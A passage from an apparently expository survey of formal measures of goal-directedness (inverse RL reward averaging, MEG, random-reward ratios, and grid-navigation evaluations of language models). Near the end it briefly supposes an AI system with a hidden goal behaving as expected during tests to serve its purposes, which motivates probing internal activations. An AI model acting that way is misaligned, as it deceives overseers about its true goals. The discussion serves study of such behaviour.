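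*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses this for the case where only the observed behavior is available. It proposes averaging all the rewards that explain the behavior. The set of these rewards is unbounded, so the paper first restricts it by limiting the optimal values and the losses from wrong actions. For a deterministic policy, the rescaled average is then the indicator reward in every state the policy visits.

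An agent with this reward may act quite differently from an agent that cares about which state it is in. Suppose we swap the two actions in the running example, so that action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 leads to state 0. An agent that prefers state 0 switches to action 1 and still reaches state 0, but an agent with the indicator reward for "go to 0" keeps taking action 0 and stays in state 1.

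Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a ten-by-ten grid. The demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They then used the averaged reward to plan in a new grid, where each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policy repeated the demonstrated actions as far as possible. This is a reasonable compromise for a robot that must act without knowing the true reward, but it gives no information about the demonstrator's goal beyond the recorded actions.

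### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

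To make a prediction, we need to know how a system with this utility function would behave, and it need not be perfectly competent. For every expected utility that some policy can achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these policies choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q includes the value of future randomness. For positive β, they are the optimal policies under an entropy bonus with weight 1/β. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal one. MEG uses whichever of these policies, written m, predicts the observed policy π best:

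MEG(π) = the maximum over m of E[Σ (log m(a|s) − log(1/k))].

Here k is the number of actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the expectation is over what happens when it follows π.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves left or right. If it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move an 80% chance, and the expected log probability of the mouse's move is −0.50. Predicting the move with a coin toss gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, which is log 2, the highest possible score for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

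A constant utility always has zero MEG. Every policy achieves the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is the completely random one, which predicts no better than chance. The same proof works for any trivial reward. Unlike the margin, MEG doesn't change when the utility function is multiplied by any nonzero number.

MEG gives a uniquely optimal policy the highest possible score, log k for each decision among k actions, and ties lower the score. Suppose the delivery robot has exactly four moves in which to reach the far corner. There are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of moves, and six of them succeed. The most random policy that always succeeds takes each of the six routes with probability 1/6, so a robot that always succeeds scores log 256 − log 6, or about 3.75, whether or not it always takes the same route. A unique optimum would score log 256, or about 5.55. With a trivial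 utility, all 256 sequences would tie, and the score would be log 256 − log 256 = 0.

In the running example, MEG gives the same result as before for state-only rewards. "Stay" and "switch" visit each state as often as an agent that tosses a coin at every step, so they earn the same as that agent under any state-only reward. The coin-tossing policy is therefore the most random policy with their expected utility, so "stay" and "switch" both score zero. "Go to 0" scores log 2 for each decision that affects the reward.

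The stone scores zero too, because it has only one possible action and a random choice therefore predicts its behavior perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard object that no behavior could score above zero in the stone's position, so the score doesn't show that the stone lacks a goal. They are right, because a system with no choices can't give evidence of a goal even if it has one.

### Two experiments with a cliff

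MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. On each move, wind pushes the agent up an extra square with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, the agent followed a good policy but took a random action with probability ε at each step. Its score with respect to the true reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.50 at ε = 0.4 and 0.04 at ε = 0.6, and stayed below 0.01 from ε = 0.7 upward. The team also trained a small neural network to find the utility function over states that best predicted the policy. This gave higher scores, which fell from 26.1 at ε = 0.1 to 1.0 at ε = 0.6 and were about 0.1 from ε = 0.7 upward.

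The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal to as many as four squares along the top row and down the last column.

| Length of the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the task gets easier, the score for the true reward falls up to a length of three but rises again at four, though MacDermott and colleagues say that it falls. They attribute the fall to more policies doing well on an easier task, which makes doing well weaker evidence of a goal. The score in the last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A narrower utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's behavior better than the reward it was optimal for. Similarly, if the delivery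 robot always takes one route, a utility function that rewards the cells along that route scores 5.55, while the true goal scores 3.75. Searching for the best-fitting utility function therefore tends to exaggerate how specific a system's goal is.

In the first row, the search found a utility function that fits worse than the true reward, although the true reward also depends only on the state. The network isn't guaranteed to find the best utility function, so its scores are only lower bounds.

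With a single goal square, an optimal policy has a MEG score of 37.8 for the true reward, but a policy with 10% random actions scores only 2.4. This is probably because the random actions lead toward the cliff as often as anywhere else. A policy with a high β almost never makes a mistake that loses so much reward, so it predicts these actions very badly, and the best fit has a β close to zero. MEG is meant to recognize imperfect agents, but for a known reward it can drop steeply as soon as an agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward.

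### Random rewards against random policies

Xu and Rivera use a different comparison. They choose a reward function at random, solve for an optimal policy, and ask how much more likely this is to produce the observed policy π than simply choosing a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

If there are N deterministic policies, the denominator is 1/N, so G(π) is N times the share of reward functions that make π optimal. A policy with G above 1 is optimal for more reward functions than average. Xu and Rivera note that choosing a policy at random is the same as choosing a random optimal policy for the zero reward. The zero reward, which made the original definition trivial, therefore serves as the baseline.

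Xu and Rivera draw the reward of each transition uniformly between −1 and 1. For the running example, we can take the shares calculated earlier for normally distributed rewards with γ = 0.5 and multiply them by four.

| Policy | G with rewards on states and actions | G with rewards on states only |
|---|---|---|
| "stay" | 0.54 | 0 |
| "switch" | 1.18 | 0 |
| "go to 0" | 1.14 | 2 |
| "go to 1" | 1.14 | 2 |

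"Switch" has the highest ratio in one column and zero in the other, so this measure is also highly sensitive to what the reward can depend on. Unlike strict realizability, it distinguishes between policies even when rewards can depend on actions. The indicator reward for "stay" still makes that policy optimal, but few other reward functions do.

The distribution of rewards matters just as much. Lazzati and Metelli also consider uniform rewards between −1 and 1, and prove that these can make one deterministic policy optimal more often than another. They see this as an unwanted bias, since it assumes something about the agent before anyone has observed it. They therefore construct a set of rewards in which every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share. If we draw rewards uniformly from that set, G is exactly 1 for every policy. Xu and Rivera's measure therefore consists entirely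 of the bias that Lazzati and Metelli remove. Anyone defending the measure would have to argue that uniform rewards are a better model of goals.

Xu and Rivera partly address this by also sampling sparse rewards, which are close to zero for all but a few states or transitions. They regard such goals as simpler, and so less likely to be contrived to fit a particular behavior. Setting most rewards to exactly zero would produce many ties, so in one experiment they gave 99% of the states tiny random rewards instead. They also describe an agent with two equally good routes to its destination, where a tiny change to the rewards on one route rules out half of the optimal policies. The measure handles this case better than strict realizability because both routes remain possible outcomes of the sampling and each gets part of the probability.

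The paper acknowledges that its definition counts a policy only if it is *exactly* optimal, which no real agent is for any non-trivial reward. A policy with one small mistake may be optimal for very few reward functions, even if it is nearly optimal for many. The paper proposes also choosing a tolerance at random, then sampling a policy whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the best. This admits other deterministic policies only when the tolerance is at least as large as the margin.

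In larger environments, Xu and Rivera use a classifier to estimate G instead of calculating it directly. They generate half of the policies from random rewards and half at random, then train the classifier to tell which is which. If it gives a policy probability p of having come from a reward, then G = p/(1 − p). In random deterministic environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed put in a state, which optimal policies did less often. When the transitions were also random, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so the classifier had little to distinguish them by.

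The results in a taxi simulation were inconclusive. In one test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They take this as a sign that the classifiers were detecting something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays in the same state.

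### Starting from a given goal

More recent work on language models mostly avoids the triviality objection by choosing the goal first. The objection depends on picking a reward function after seeing the behavior. If we give a system a task and ask how well its behavior fits that task, we can no longer choose a constant or indicator reward to explain the behavior.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means it uses them fully, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best. This separates having a goal from the ability to achieve it, which optimality alone cannot do. The stone still can't be given a score, because its best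 performance and its random performance are the same.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on grids with 7 to 15 squares per side. Many of these grids have several shortest routes, so the team counts any optimal move as correct, which amounts to accepting a set of optimal policies rather than a single one. Another of their measures, however, calculates the distance between the model's choices and a policy that chooses among the optimal moves with equal probability. Where two moves are equally good, a model that always picks the same one is 0.31 bits away from this policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though every move it makes is optimal.

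The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The second result is better evidence of a goal than success on one grid, because a fixed list of moves would fail once the grid was rotated.

One of the grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of its attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% without the key. On another grid with a useless key, it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. A reward for the goal square alone doesn't explain this preference, but a reward with a small bonus for the key might. It is unclear which of the two rewards describes the model's goal.

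Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such questions have no general answer. They ask how one could distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this particular cheese, wants to eat it now, or just wants to stop being hungry. Any goal can be made more specific by adding another condition, and behavior in one environment rarely shows which conditions belong to it. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right for the measures above, since each depends on a choice of variables, rewards or tasks. But an observer can often rule out particular alternatives by changing the environment, for example by moving the key farther from the shortest route.

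Arghal and colleagues have another reason to doubt that behavior is enough. A system with a different goal could behave as expected during a test if that served its purposes. They therefore also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. No condition on optimal policies could provide this kind of evidence, because a program that plans a route and a table that lists the same moves have the same policy, and the same reward functions make both uniquely optimal.

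*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, includes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari of whether a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. The test draws on American case law about intent. At the test's lowest level, a system has no representation of a goal and only reacts. At the second level, it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at the third, it keeps the goal within a single context.
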